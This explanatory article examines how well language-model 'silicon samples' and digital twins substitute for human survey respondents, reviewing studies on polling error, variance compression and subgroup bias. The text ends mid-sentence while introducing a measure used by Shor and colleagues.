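# The limits of language models as substitutes for human research participants

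## How language models are used in place of research participants

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a passage will continue by training on large amounts of text. Since about 2022, researchers, pollsters and companies have used such models to answer surveys, interviews and experiments as if they were people. A *simulated participant* is a language model prompted to answer a study as a person would, and a set of simulated participants is a *silicon sample* or *synthetic sample*. When silicon samples work, they give roughly the same results as a human sample for a small fraction of the money and time. They can also give believable results that are wrong, perhaps only about some groups, and the errors may go unnoticed because silicon samples are used to avoid asking people.

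### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how American adults would vote, or how they feel about a new tax. The researcher needs a list of people to represent that population. An existing survey can supply one, since its respondents have already given their age, race, income, party and so on. The researcher uses each row of the list to write a *persona prompt*, the text that tells the model whom to answer as. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced silicon sampling, uses first-person prompts such as "Racially, I am white. I am male. Financially, I am upper-class." The wording can be coarse. One of the paper's studies described everyone between 40 and 60 as "old", and anyone earning $15,000 to $50,000 a year as "poor".

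The researcher then asks the model the survey question. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human respondents, has published a working prompt for this. The prompt instructs the model to act as a substitute for a human respondent, gives it the persona, the question and the answer options, and tells it to repeat one of the options word for word.

The researcher can take the text that the model returns. A language model also computes a probability for every possible next word, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can see how likely each option was. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, a backstory followed by the words "In 2016, I voted for". They added up the probabilities of "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and the other variants, did the same for the other candidate, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1.

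Averaging the probabilities of each persona's answers can give a very different result from taking each persona's most likely answer. If 1,000 identical personas each have a 60 percent probability of voting for Trump, averaging gives him 60 percent of the sample, while taking the most likely answers gives him all of it. Verasight prompts the model for the response "that you think is most likely", which pushes towards the unanimous result.

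Finally the researcher repeats this for everyone on the list and adds up. In symbols:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B

Here V is an answer, P(B) is the share of the population with backstory B, and P(V | B) is the probability that the model gives answer V when prompted with that backstory. Argyle and colleagues proposed the procedure because people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model prompted without a backstory gives a skewed picture of the public. Drawing the backstories from a representative survey corrects P(B) but not P(V | B). If the model mispredicts how poor rural women vote, its estimate for them will still be wrong even when the survey includes them in the right proportion.

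Researchers have choices to make at every step. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, the temperature (a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers on a scale. Argyle and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which they did not tune, for the studies that generated text. Using more computation does not obviously help. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of drawing samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The fast samples were at least as good as the slow ones, but both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

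### Group personas, digital twins and interviews

Simulated participants differ mainly in how much information about a real person the prompt contains. The method that uses the least is to ask a chatbot to make up a voter and then question that voter. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab whom Karpas (2026) interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, considers this the weakest option because models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, which he calls the "average persona effect". This matters in politics because outliers are often the people who change other people's minds.

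A more elaborate approach is to use a group persona. The prompt lists a few traits, and the researcher makes sure they occur as often in the sample as in the population. The answers don't represent any particular person, even when the traits come from a real survey row, so the researcher can at most expect them to be accurate for the group as a whole. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that they did not expect their silicon subjects to match individual humans.

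A reason for that modesty is that people who share demographic traits can still behave differently. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić examines one demographic profile from a national dietary survey: white women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet. Their actual energy intake varies widely, on a scale from 500 to 2,500 kilocalories a day. A model prompted with only those traits cannot tell these women apart.

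A *digital twin* is a simulated participant built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe the best-known case, in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts in the prompts. Researchers can compare each twin's answers with those of the person it is based on. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this across 19 studies and 164 outcomes in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*.

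Both group personas and twins can also give free-text answers, as in an interview. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) is an early example. In Gligorić's dietary example, the model receives a profile and a request to list everything eaten in the past 24 hours, and it returns entries such as 150 grams of grilled chicken and 77 grams of sweet tea.

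Free-text answers can also be converted into ratings. A method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive lets the model write freely about a product and then measures how close the text is in meaning to a reference statement for each point of the scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by how much people wanted to buy them at about 90 percent of human test-retest reliability, which is how consistently people answer when asked twice. That is a good result for a company choosing between products, but a method could rank products correctly and still be quite wrong about any given kind of customer.

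### Why people want them, and who sells them in 2026

The first reason to use language models in place of research participants is to save money and time. Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for the simulated half of their first study.

Human respondents are also hard to recruit. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. Careful pollsters have the same problem, though it is less visible. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 92 percent for a survey in August 2026, but this counts only people who had already joined the panel. The rate is 3 percent when people who declined to join or later dropped out are included.

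Cheap online surveys that anyone can join may already include AI respondents. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts could hypothetically make $30,000 a month by filling in such surveys. Researchers who use these surveys instead of a language model may therefore still collect an unknown number of AI-generated answers.

Anthis and colleagues add some uses that no human sample could serve, such as exploring how people might have behaved had history gone differently. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. Gligorić mainly suggests a more modest use, testing three wordings of a question on simulated respondents and fixing the confusing ones before any human sees them.

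Companies' use of simulated participants has gone well beyond pilot projects. Simile, a year-old startup in Palo Alto that surveys AI "twins" of real consumers, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). Its stated goal is to model all eight billion people. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, and Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront are also clients. Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 percent.

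Older firms are also moving toward digital twins. YouGov (2026) promotes its own as "fundamentally different – and better". StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* describes a product in which each simulated respondent is a copy of a real, anonymized person. Verasight reports that Gallup has begun research on twins.

Political campaigns are another market. Novelli's team has drawn up rules for them that would let a party use a simulated focus group for internal brainstorming but never to decide whether to enter an alliance. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried silicon samples on the American midterm elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* checked synthetic data against 14 Senate races.

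Pew Research Center does not use language models in place of survey respondents. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) wrote, "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Almost everyone in this market, including the sceptics, has a commercial interest in whether models can replace human participants. Simile and StatSocial sell digital twins, and Verasight, one of the sceptics, sells access to human respondents.

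### *Out of One, Many* and algorithmic fidelity

The use of language models in place of research participants grew out of a response to an old criticism, that models absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases rather than one, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right backstory can elicit a particular group's bias. They defined *algorithmic fidelity* as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups.

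"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) proposed four tests for language models used in place of human participants. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones, and should be able to work out the persona's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt. The patterns linking ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. The paper set no numerical threshold for these tests and called instead for repeated support across many groups and data sources.

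The first study in "Out of One, Many" used GPT-3 to simulate each of 2,107 survey respondents. The respondents and their simulated counterparts each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, and 2,873 other people judged the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They were a little less accurate at guessing the writer's party from GPT-3's lists, with 52.8 percent correct compared with 60.1 percent for the human lists.

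The best-known study by Argyle and colleagues compared the two-party vote reported by respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, with the vote GPT-3 predicted for them.

| Election | Republican candidate | GPT-3 | ANES respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Romney | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | Trump | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | Trump | 47.2% | 41.2% |

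GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 row is a real prediction. It is also the least accurate of the three, and the error changed direction, from too few Republican votes to too many.

The match looks stronger for individual respondents. In 2020, GPT-3 picked the same candidate as the human in 89 percent of cases. But the backstories already included the respondent's party and ideology, and a strong partisan's vote is easy to predict without a language model. Agreement was 97 percent among strong partisans. Among pure independents, whose party label doesn't help predict their vote, it was 59 percent in 2012, 62 percent in 2016 and 53 percent in 2020, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Argyle and colleagues fairly point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but pollsters run polls because of the people whose answers they can't guess.

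In the last study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven ANES questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated. The simulated values differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average, and the simulated associations were slightly weaker. From results like these, they concluded that researchers could use such models before collecting human data, or even without collecting any, after establishing the models' fidelity to human responses on the topic being studied.

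### Three kinds of failure, and how to measure them

A silicon sample can produce the wrong *topline*, or result for the whole sample, such as 60 percent support for a tax that 45 percent of people support. Its answers can also vary less than human answers do, which is called *variance compression*. Finally, its errors can be larger for some groups than for others. A *subgroup error* is the gap between simulated and human results within one group, such as Black adults or low-income adults.

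These failures can occur separately. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 30 percent of one and 70 percent of the other support the tax. If a model estimates support at 50 percent in both groups, its overall estimate is correct, but its estimate for each group is off by 20 points. If it instead estimates 10 and 90 percent, the overall estimate is still correct and each group estimate is still off by 20 points, this time because the model exaggerates the difference between the groups. Anthis and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a simulation includes many different groups but makes the members of each group alike.

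A small example on a five-point scale shows what the common measures pick up.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The mean is 3 in both rows, so a company that reported only averages would show an exact match, even though the model's answers include none of the strong opinions that people gave.

*Error in percentage points* is the difference between the model's share and the human participants' share for an answer. The model's share is 40 points too high for the middle answer and 10 points too low for each of the other four, so its average absolute error is 16 points. Subgroup error is the same difference calculated within one group.

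The *ratio of standard deviations* measures how spread out the model's answers are relative to people's. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 1.2 for the humans and 0.2 for the model. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the ratio is 0.447 to 1.095, or 0.41. A ratio of 1 means the two sets of answers are equally spread out, and a ratio below 1 is variance compression.

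*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. Here that is half of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.40. It is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one row into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how far apart the old and new answers are.

*Earth mover's distance* takes account of how far apart the answers are. It treats the human answers as heaps of earth along the scale and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to form the model's heaps. Here, 10 percent moves two steps from answer 1 to answer 3, and another 10 percent moves one step from answer 2, which makes 0.3. The upper half of the scale needs the same again, for a total of 0.6 points. If a tenth of a sample moves from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", earth mover's distance is 0.4, compared with 0.1 if they move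 a single step. Total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases. Some researchers divide earth mover's distance by the length of the scale, which would turn the 0.6 into 0.15.

All of these measures compare one group with another. Digital twins need measures that compare each person with their copy. The obvious one is *individual accuracy*, the share of answers on which twin and human agree, but variance compression can raise it. In the example, a program that answered 3 for everybody would be right 40 percent of the time without using any information about individuals. If the model's answers in the table were assigned to people at random, 36 percent would match, compared with only 26 percent for randomly assigned answers with the true human spread.

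People don't always give the same answer when asked again later, so many researchers divide accuracy by *test-retest agreement*, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeat themselves 80 percent of the time and twins match them 68 percent of the time, the ratio is 85 percent. Anthis and colleagues also report a ratio of 85 percent for Park's interview-based twins, which means the twins' share of correct answers was lower than 85 percent.

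*Correlation across people* measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. It is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they show no such relationship. It ignores constant errors, so if every twin answered exactly one point above its human, the correlation would be 1 and the accuracy zero. Correlations across countries or questions can look similar but measure something different. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The higher correlation reflects a fair amount of information about differences between countries but none about differences between people in the same country.

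## Opinion polls repeated with simulated respondents

The simplest way to check simulated respondents is to give them the questions from a poll that people have already answered and compare the overall results. The averages are often close on questions that pollsters ask frequently, but the errors can be several times larger on less familiar questions.

### Close averages and unreliable relationships

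Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, ran an early version of this check on ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They built personas from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had the model answer as each persona, rating 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold feelings) to 100 (very warm feelings).

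The simulated scores had averages close to the human ones but varied less. This matters even when researchers only want an average, because they use the spread of answers to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for human scores and 10 for simulated scores. The sample needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who planned a human survey from the simulated scores would recruit about a sixth of the people needed.

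Bisbee and colleagues also compared regression coefficients from the simulated and human data. A coefficient estimates how much an answer changes with one trait while the others stay the same, for example how much warmer Republicans feel towards Christians than Democrats of the same age, race and income do. In the simulated data, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from their human counterparts, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 percent at the usual threshold. Of the coefficients that differed significantly, 32 percent had the opposite sign, which is about 15 percent of all the coefficients.

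This seems to conflict with the finding by Argyle and colleagues that GPT-3 reproduced the associations between survey answers almost exactly. But they measured those associations with Cramér's V, which has no sign. Its value is the same whether older people are more or less likely to support a policy, so it can't detect a relationship that the model has reversed. Their model was also given eleven of each person's other answers, which is much more information than a demographic profile. Bisbee and colleagues found that their results got worse when they left party and ideology out of the personas.

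The simulated answers were also unstable. Small changes in the wording of the prompt changed the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Poll results that can't be reproduced are a poor basis for research, even if they were accurate the first time.

Newer models may give more consistent results when a survey is repeated. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and recruited three human samples through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They also tried different ways of creating the simulated respondents, from a single prompt for a whole batch to a two-stage method that first writes a diverse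 set of personas and then expands it. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human results.

Three weeks is short compared with the three months in Bisbee and colleagues' study, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time. Still, the experiment shows that getting the same answer twice doesn't establish that the answer is accurate, because a simulation can repeat the same error every time.

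### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, a company that sells human surveys, has published a series of reports comparing its own surveys with simulated ones. It benefits when simulation looks bad, but its reports are still useful because they cover many kinds of question and include results that favour the models.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the errors for Donald Trump's approval rating and the generic ballot ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The generic ballot is the question of which party's candidate someone would vote for in a congressional election. A random sample of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so even the best model's error was larger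 than sampling error would explain. That model overstated disapproval of Trump.

Questions such as whether people approve of Trump are easy for a language model because pollsters have published the results for years, often broken down by party, age and race, and training data from the internet will include many of them. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* therefore added questions that the public debates less often. The error was about 4 points on Trump's approval rating and 11.3 points on a question about immigration. Using GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did not reliably reduce the error, and neither did adding information about the respondents.

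The gap was wider still for a system of digital twins called THESEUS. Verasight found that it came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, errors that many human pollsters would accept. But it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions, so its accuracy on the two political questions was a poor guide to its accuracy on the others.

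Verasight tried newer models, combinations of several models and a feed of live news. None of these helped, and some made the answers worse. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With randomly chosen people, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. Adding simulated respondents gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer but does not correct the error in that average.

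Verasight also tested market research, because companies mostly want to know about products. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* compared GPT-5's answers with those of more than 1,500 adults on questions about coffee: which coffee companies they had heard of, how much they wanted coffee, and whether some autumn drinks appealed to them. Verasight had invented the drinks for the study, so GPT-5 could not have learned from earlier polls about them.

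For the next round, in December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 adults. Letting other people choose the questions answers the suspicion that Verasight picked ones the models would fail. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* concludes that simulated data is best suited to political research and calls this "a damning finding" because the political results were already so inaccurate.

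### Answers that disappear

Verasight's simulated respondents also seldom gave some of the answers that were uncommon among people. In the first report, about 3 percent of people answered "don't know", but the simulated respondents almost never did. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, a companion to the fourth report, lists answers chosen by more than 5 percent of people but fewer than 1 percent of simulated respondents.

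Three percent is a small error in a presidential approval rating. Leaving out "don't know" would matter more in a poll about an obscure bill or a local official, where it can be the most common answer and the most useful one to a campaign. The simulated sample would show firm views about something most people have never heard of.

Some of this failure probably comes from the procedure, because Verasight asked the models for the most likely answer. If 6 percent of people in every demographic group would choose "don't know", it is not the most likely answer for any persona, so the simulated poll would show 0 percent even if the model could estimate the human percentages perfectly. Verasight's results are therefore good evidence about a common way of running simulated polls, but weaker evidence about how well the models can estimate those percentages.

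### The companies' own evidence

The companies that sell simulated respondents report much better results. StatSocial states that its digital twins differ by an average of 3.3 points from results published by Pew Research Center, Gallup and Nielsen, which measures media audiences. It puts the usual error of online panels that anyone can join at 5 to 6 points. The company says its twins do better because each starts from the observed behaviour of a real individual, while cheaper products start from population averages.

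StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) covers 19 topic categories and adds the Census and the Federal Reserve to the list of benchmarks. It also advertises a result "within 0.7 pts of the actual 2024 popular vote" for both candidates.

StatSocial sells the twins, chose the benchmarks and did the scoring, which is a reason for caution, but its numbers are quite believable. Verasight, which has the opposite interest, measured errors of about 2 points on the two most familiar political questions, smaller than StatSocial's average error. Published benchmarks tend to be familiar because someone has already asked the question and put the answer online. Both companies could be right if StatSocial mostly tested questions whose answers already exist and Verasight included some whose answers don't.

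The 2024 vote is an extreme case, since the result was public well before 2026. A model could have learned it in training, and a developer could have adjusted the system until its output matched. Some of the other benchmarks, from the Census and the Federal Reserve, mostly measure facts about households rather than opinions. A record of someone's behaviour may predict these facts better than it predicts what the person thinks about a new law.

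Gallup has started more carefully. It interviews members of its panel, builds an agent from each person's interview and survey answers, and has the agents predict responses to new questions. Gallup says the agents' combined answers approximate a random sample, and it is still testing where simulation is reliable, where it is biased and where it doesn't work at all. It has commercial interests on both sides, since it would like to sell a good simulation but also has a much older business in human polls to protect.

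### The 2026 Senate elections

Forecasting a future election avoids the problem of memory, because no model can have read the result. Verasight simulated 14 competitive Senate races and froze its forecasts five weeks before the 2026 midterms.

The study began with a table that divides the American population into 21 million combinations of traits, and adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for how many people identify with each party. It then drew 1,000 personas per state and had GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, give the probability that each would vote for each candidate. Using probabilities keeps minority answers from disappearing.

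Verasight scored the forecasts on the two-party margin, the gap between the Democratic and Republican candidates' shares of the vote. Its main measure was root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error across races, which gives more weight to large misses. Verasight compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
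| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared error is the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the simulation and the polls comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans. Without that lean, the two methods are less than a point apart.

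These results are somewhat encouraging for simulation. The simulation involved no interviews in any of the 14 states, yet it came within two points of an average of human polls, which is normally more accurate than a single poll. It might be better than nothing in a state with hardly any polling. Fourteen races are also too few to measure a difference this small with confidence, particularly when the errors mostly lean the same way. The scores are based on preliminary returns from November 5, so they could still change.

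But some of the simulation's accuracy comes from the human data it used rather than from GPT-6 Sol. The 2024 results already show roughly how each state votes, and Pew's party figures come from interviews with real people. A forecaster could correct the next simulation by subtracting 5.7 points only if the lean stayed the same from one election to the next, and GPT-3's lean changed direction between 2016 and 2020.

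StatSocial's error of 0.7 points in each candidate's share is at most 1.4 points in the margin, which is still far below 8.3. Part of the gap is to be expected, since errors in individual states can cancel out in a national total. The rest could reflect better twins or knowing the answer in advance, and a test on a past election can't separate the two.

Verasight used the same method to simulate several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were not yet out. Once they are, the method can be tested on opinions as well as votes.

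### Whether group differences come out too large or too small

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026). The team gave AI models profiles of people and compared the simulated survey results with those of high-quality polls. They concluded that the synthetic surveys did a poor job of estimating the public mood. The surveys were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Unlike Verasight, Pew is a nonprofit and doesn't sell surveys to clients, but its reputation rests on interviewing real people.

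In a chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) also reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when people were more divided.

Verasight's findings on groups partly agree. In its first report, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump reached 15. A sample of 1,500 adults would include roughly 180 Black respondents, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling error in the human poll is unlikely to explain the full 15 points. The report also found a 30-point error for one smaller group, but this is much weaker evidence, because a group that makes up 1 percent of the sample would have 15 members and a margin of error of about 25 points.

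The two organisations disagree about the direction of the errors. With THESEUS, Verasight found average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It reported that the model pulled every group towards an even split, which makes the parties look more alike. The errors for the two parties are therefore in opposite directions and partly cancel out across all respondents, where the average error was 6.6 points.

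One possible reason for the disagreement is that the parties' views are unusually far apart. If only 5 percent of Democrats approve of Trump, a model's estimate can be at most 5 points too low, so any larger error must be an overestimate, which narrows the gap between the parties. Men and women, or younger and older adults, often differ by only a few points, which leaves a model more room to exaggerate the difference. This can't be the full explanation, because the Senate simulation also understated demographic divides. Its estimates for groups had a correlation of 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll, but the differences between groups were too small, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

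How researchers collect the answers may also matter. If 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another support a policy, averaging correct probabilities gives the true 10-point gap, while taking each persona's most likely answer gives 0 percent in one group and 100 percent in the other. Taking the most likely answer would therefore produce both of Pew's patterns, exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers, even if the model's probabilities were accurate for both groups. The Senate simulation used probabilities and found compressed differences, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two studies also differed in their questions, personas and models, so the explanation is only plausible. Testing it would require using both procedures on the same questions.

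*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) prompted three leading models with personas and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to education and values. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Pew and Verasight could therefore have found opposite patterns even with identical methods, by asking about different topics.

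Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. A model that got the overall average right and only understated the difference between two equally sized groups would still be more accurate than the average. To do worse, it would have to more than double the difference, reverse it, or get the overall average wrong. The comparison slightly favors the average, because it comes from the human survey, which a researcher using simulation wouldn't have. But on this evidence, a researcher who does have the human average would do better to ignore the models' group estimates. Ratto found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, including people with lower incomes and racial and ethnic minorities.

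### What a matching topline cannot show

A program can closely match the overall result of a familiar poll question without modeling voters. Trump's approval rating seldom moves by more than a few points in a month, so a program that copied last month's polling average would usually be about as accurate as THESEUS, which had an error of 2.1 points. To show that a simulation adds something, a company would have to show that it is more accurate than this copy, especially when opinion changes.

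Suppose a scandal lowers a president's poll numbers by 8 points in a week. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, would probably detect the drop. A simulated sample could detect it only if the model had some information about the scandal and correctly predicted how people would react. Verasight's experiment with live news gives little reason to expect that. A company whose simulations had matched the previous fifty polls would have no warning that the next simulation was wrong.

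The statistician Ambuj Tewari states the objection more generally in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an essay that appeared on AM 920 The Answer. He argues that surveys are instruments for measuring what people think, and that nobody would trust a thermometer that estimated the temperature by consulting an AI model. Verasight likewise distinguishes predictions from measurements.

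The analogy makes human polls look somewhat better than they are. When only 3 percent of the people a pollster approaches answer, the pollster has to weight their answers to correct for ways they differ from the other 97 percent, and assume they are otherwise similar. This is also a kind of prediction. But each interview still adds a fact about what someone thinks now, and enough of these facts can prove the pollster's assumptions wrong. Adding another 4,500 simulated respondents to THESEUS provided no such facts.

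Simulations are therefore hard to check on new questions, where they would be most valuable. Someone with a new question can test the model on old ones, but THESEUS was about seven times less accurate on its worst new question than on the generic ballot. The direct way to check the answer to a new question is to ask some people.

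## Errors by income, education and race

Errors in a simulated survey can cancel out in the overall result even when they are large for a small minority. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 15 points among 12 percent of the sample, roughly the share of Americans who are Black, and understates it by 2 points among the other 88 percent. The first error raises the overall estimate by 0.12 × 15 = 1.80 points and the second lowers it by 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, so the estimate is off by only 0.04 points, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

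In real data, large errors for individual groups can partly cancel out in the estimate for the whole sample. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), compares simulated answers with those of 17,673 Americans on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. GPT-3.5's estimates of support for each policy were off by an average of 10.3 points for the whole sample, but by 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. The overall error is smaller than all three, so the model must often have erred in opposite directions for different groups.

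To find these errors, researchers have to compare results group by group. They have done this for income, education, race and nationality, but some of their comparisons show less than they seem to.

### Whose opinions the early models matched

The best-known audit, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, March 2023), compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 American demographic groups. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In the main test, the models received no persona prompt, because the researchers wanted to know whose opinions a model's answers resemble by default.

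The alignment score starts from the earth mover's distance between the model's probabilities and the group's answers:

alignment = average over all questions of 1 − (earth mover's distance ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of answer options, so the greatest possible distance is N − 1. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers are identical. The earlier five-point example, with a distance of 0.6, would score 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85.

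None of the models resembled the American public very closely. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The groups that matched poorly with all nine models included people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

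The results for income and education were more complicated and depended on the model's training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, while an *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to be a helpful assistant. The table gives some scores for two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
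| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Black | 0.796 | 0.701 |
| White | 0.784 | 0.698 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model fitted poorer and less educated people better than richer and more educated people, and the tuned model did the reverse. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's tuned models had shifted towards liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. On income, though, only two of the five tuned models they tested, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, fitted the richest group better than the poorest. The other three still fitted the poorest group best or nearly best.

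The income gap is also small. For text-davinci-003 it is 0.016, or about 0.06 of a step on a five-point scale, where the model's average distance would be 1.23 steps from the poorest group and 1.17 from the richest. Tuning worsened the model's match to everyone, and somewhat more to the poor. Much of the overall decline probably comes from variance compression, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer.

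Race made almost no difference to how well text-davinci-003 matched people. The fit was better for Black adults than for White adults by only 0.003. The gap between liberals and very conservative people was 0.060, nearly four times the income gap.

A model can score high on this test without having learned much about a group. The smallest model, ada, scored highest for poor people, at 0.833, although davinci is 500 times larger. This is probably because a weak model spreads its probability fairly evenly over the answers, and an even spread is never very far from how a large group answers. In the five-point example, a model that gave each answer 20 percent would score 0.90, higher than the example model's 0.85. The base models' better fit with poor people could therefore mean only that poor people's answers were more evenly spread.

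These scores come from models without a persona prompt, so they also don't show how well a model would answer *as* a poor person. Santurkar and colleagues tested this separately for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, keeping whichever of three ways of describing the group worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were imitating, but none of the disparities between groups disappeared. With these prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 0.733 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.740 for people earning $100,000 or more. It again matched Black adults slightly better than White adults, scoring 0.755 and 0.742 respectively.

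This is good evidence that two OpenAI models from 2022 matched richer and more educated Americans a little better, but weak evidence about current models, which were trained very differently.

### Groups that agree more are easier to predict

A model can be more accurate for one group just because its members agree with each other more. Suppose 90 percent of rich people and 60 percent of poor people oppose a tax, and a model answers "oppose" for everyone. It will be right about 90 percent of the rich and 60 percent of the poor. Anyone who relies on the simulation will be wrong about the poor much more often, but this gap is not evidence that the model has learned less about them.

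One way to separate the two is to compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer. Shor and colleagues use a measure called *proportionate reduction in error*:

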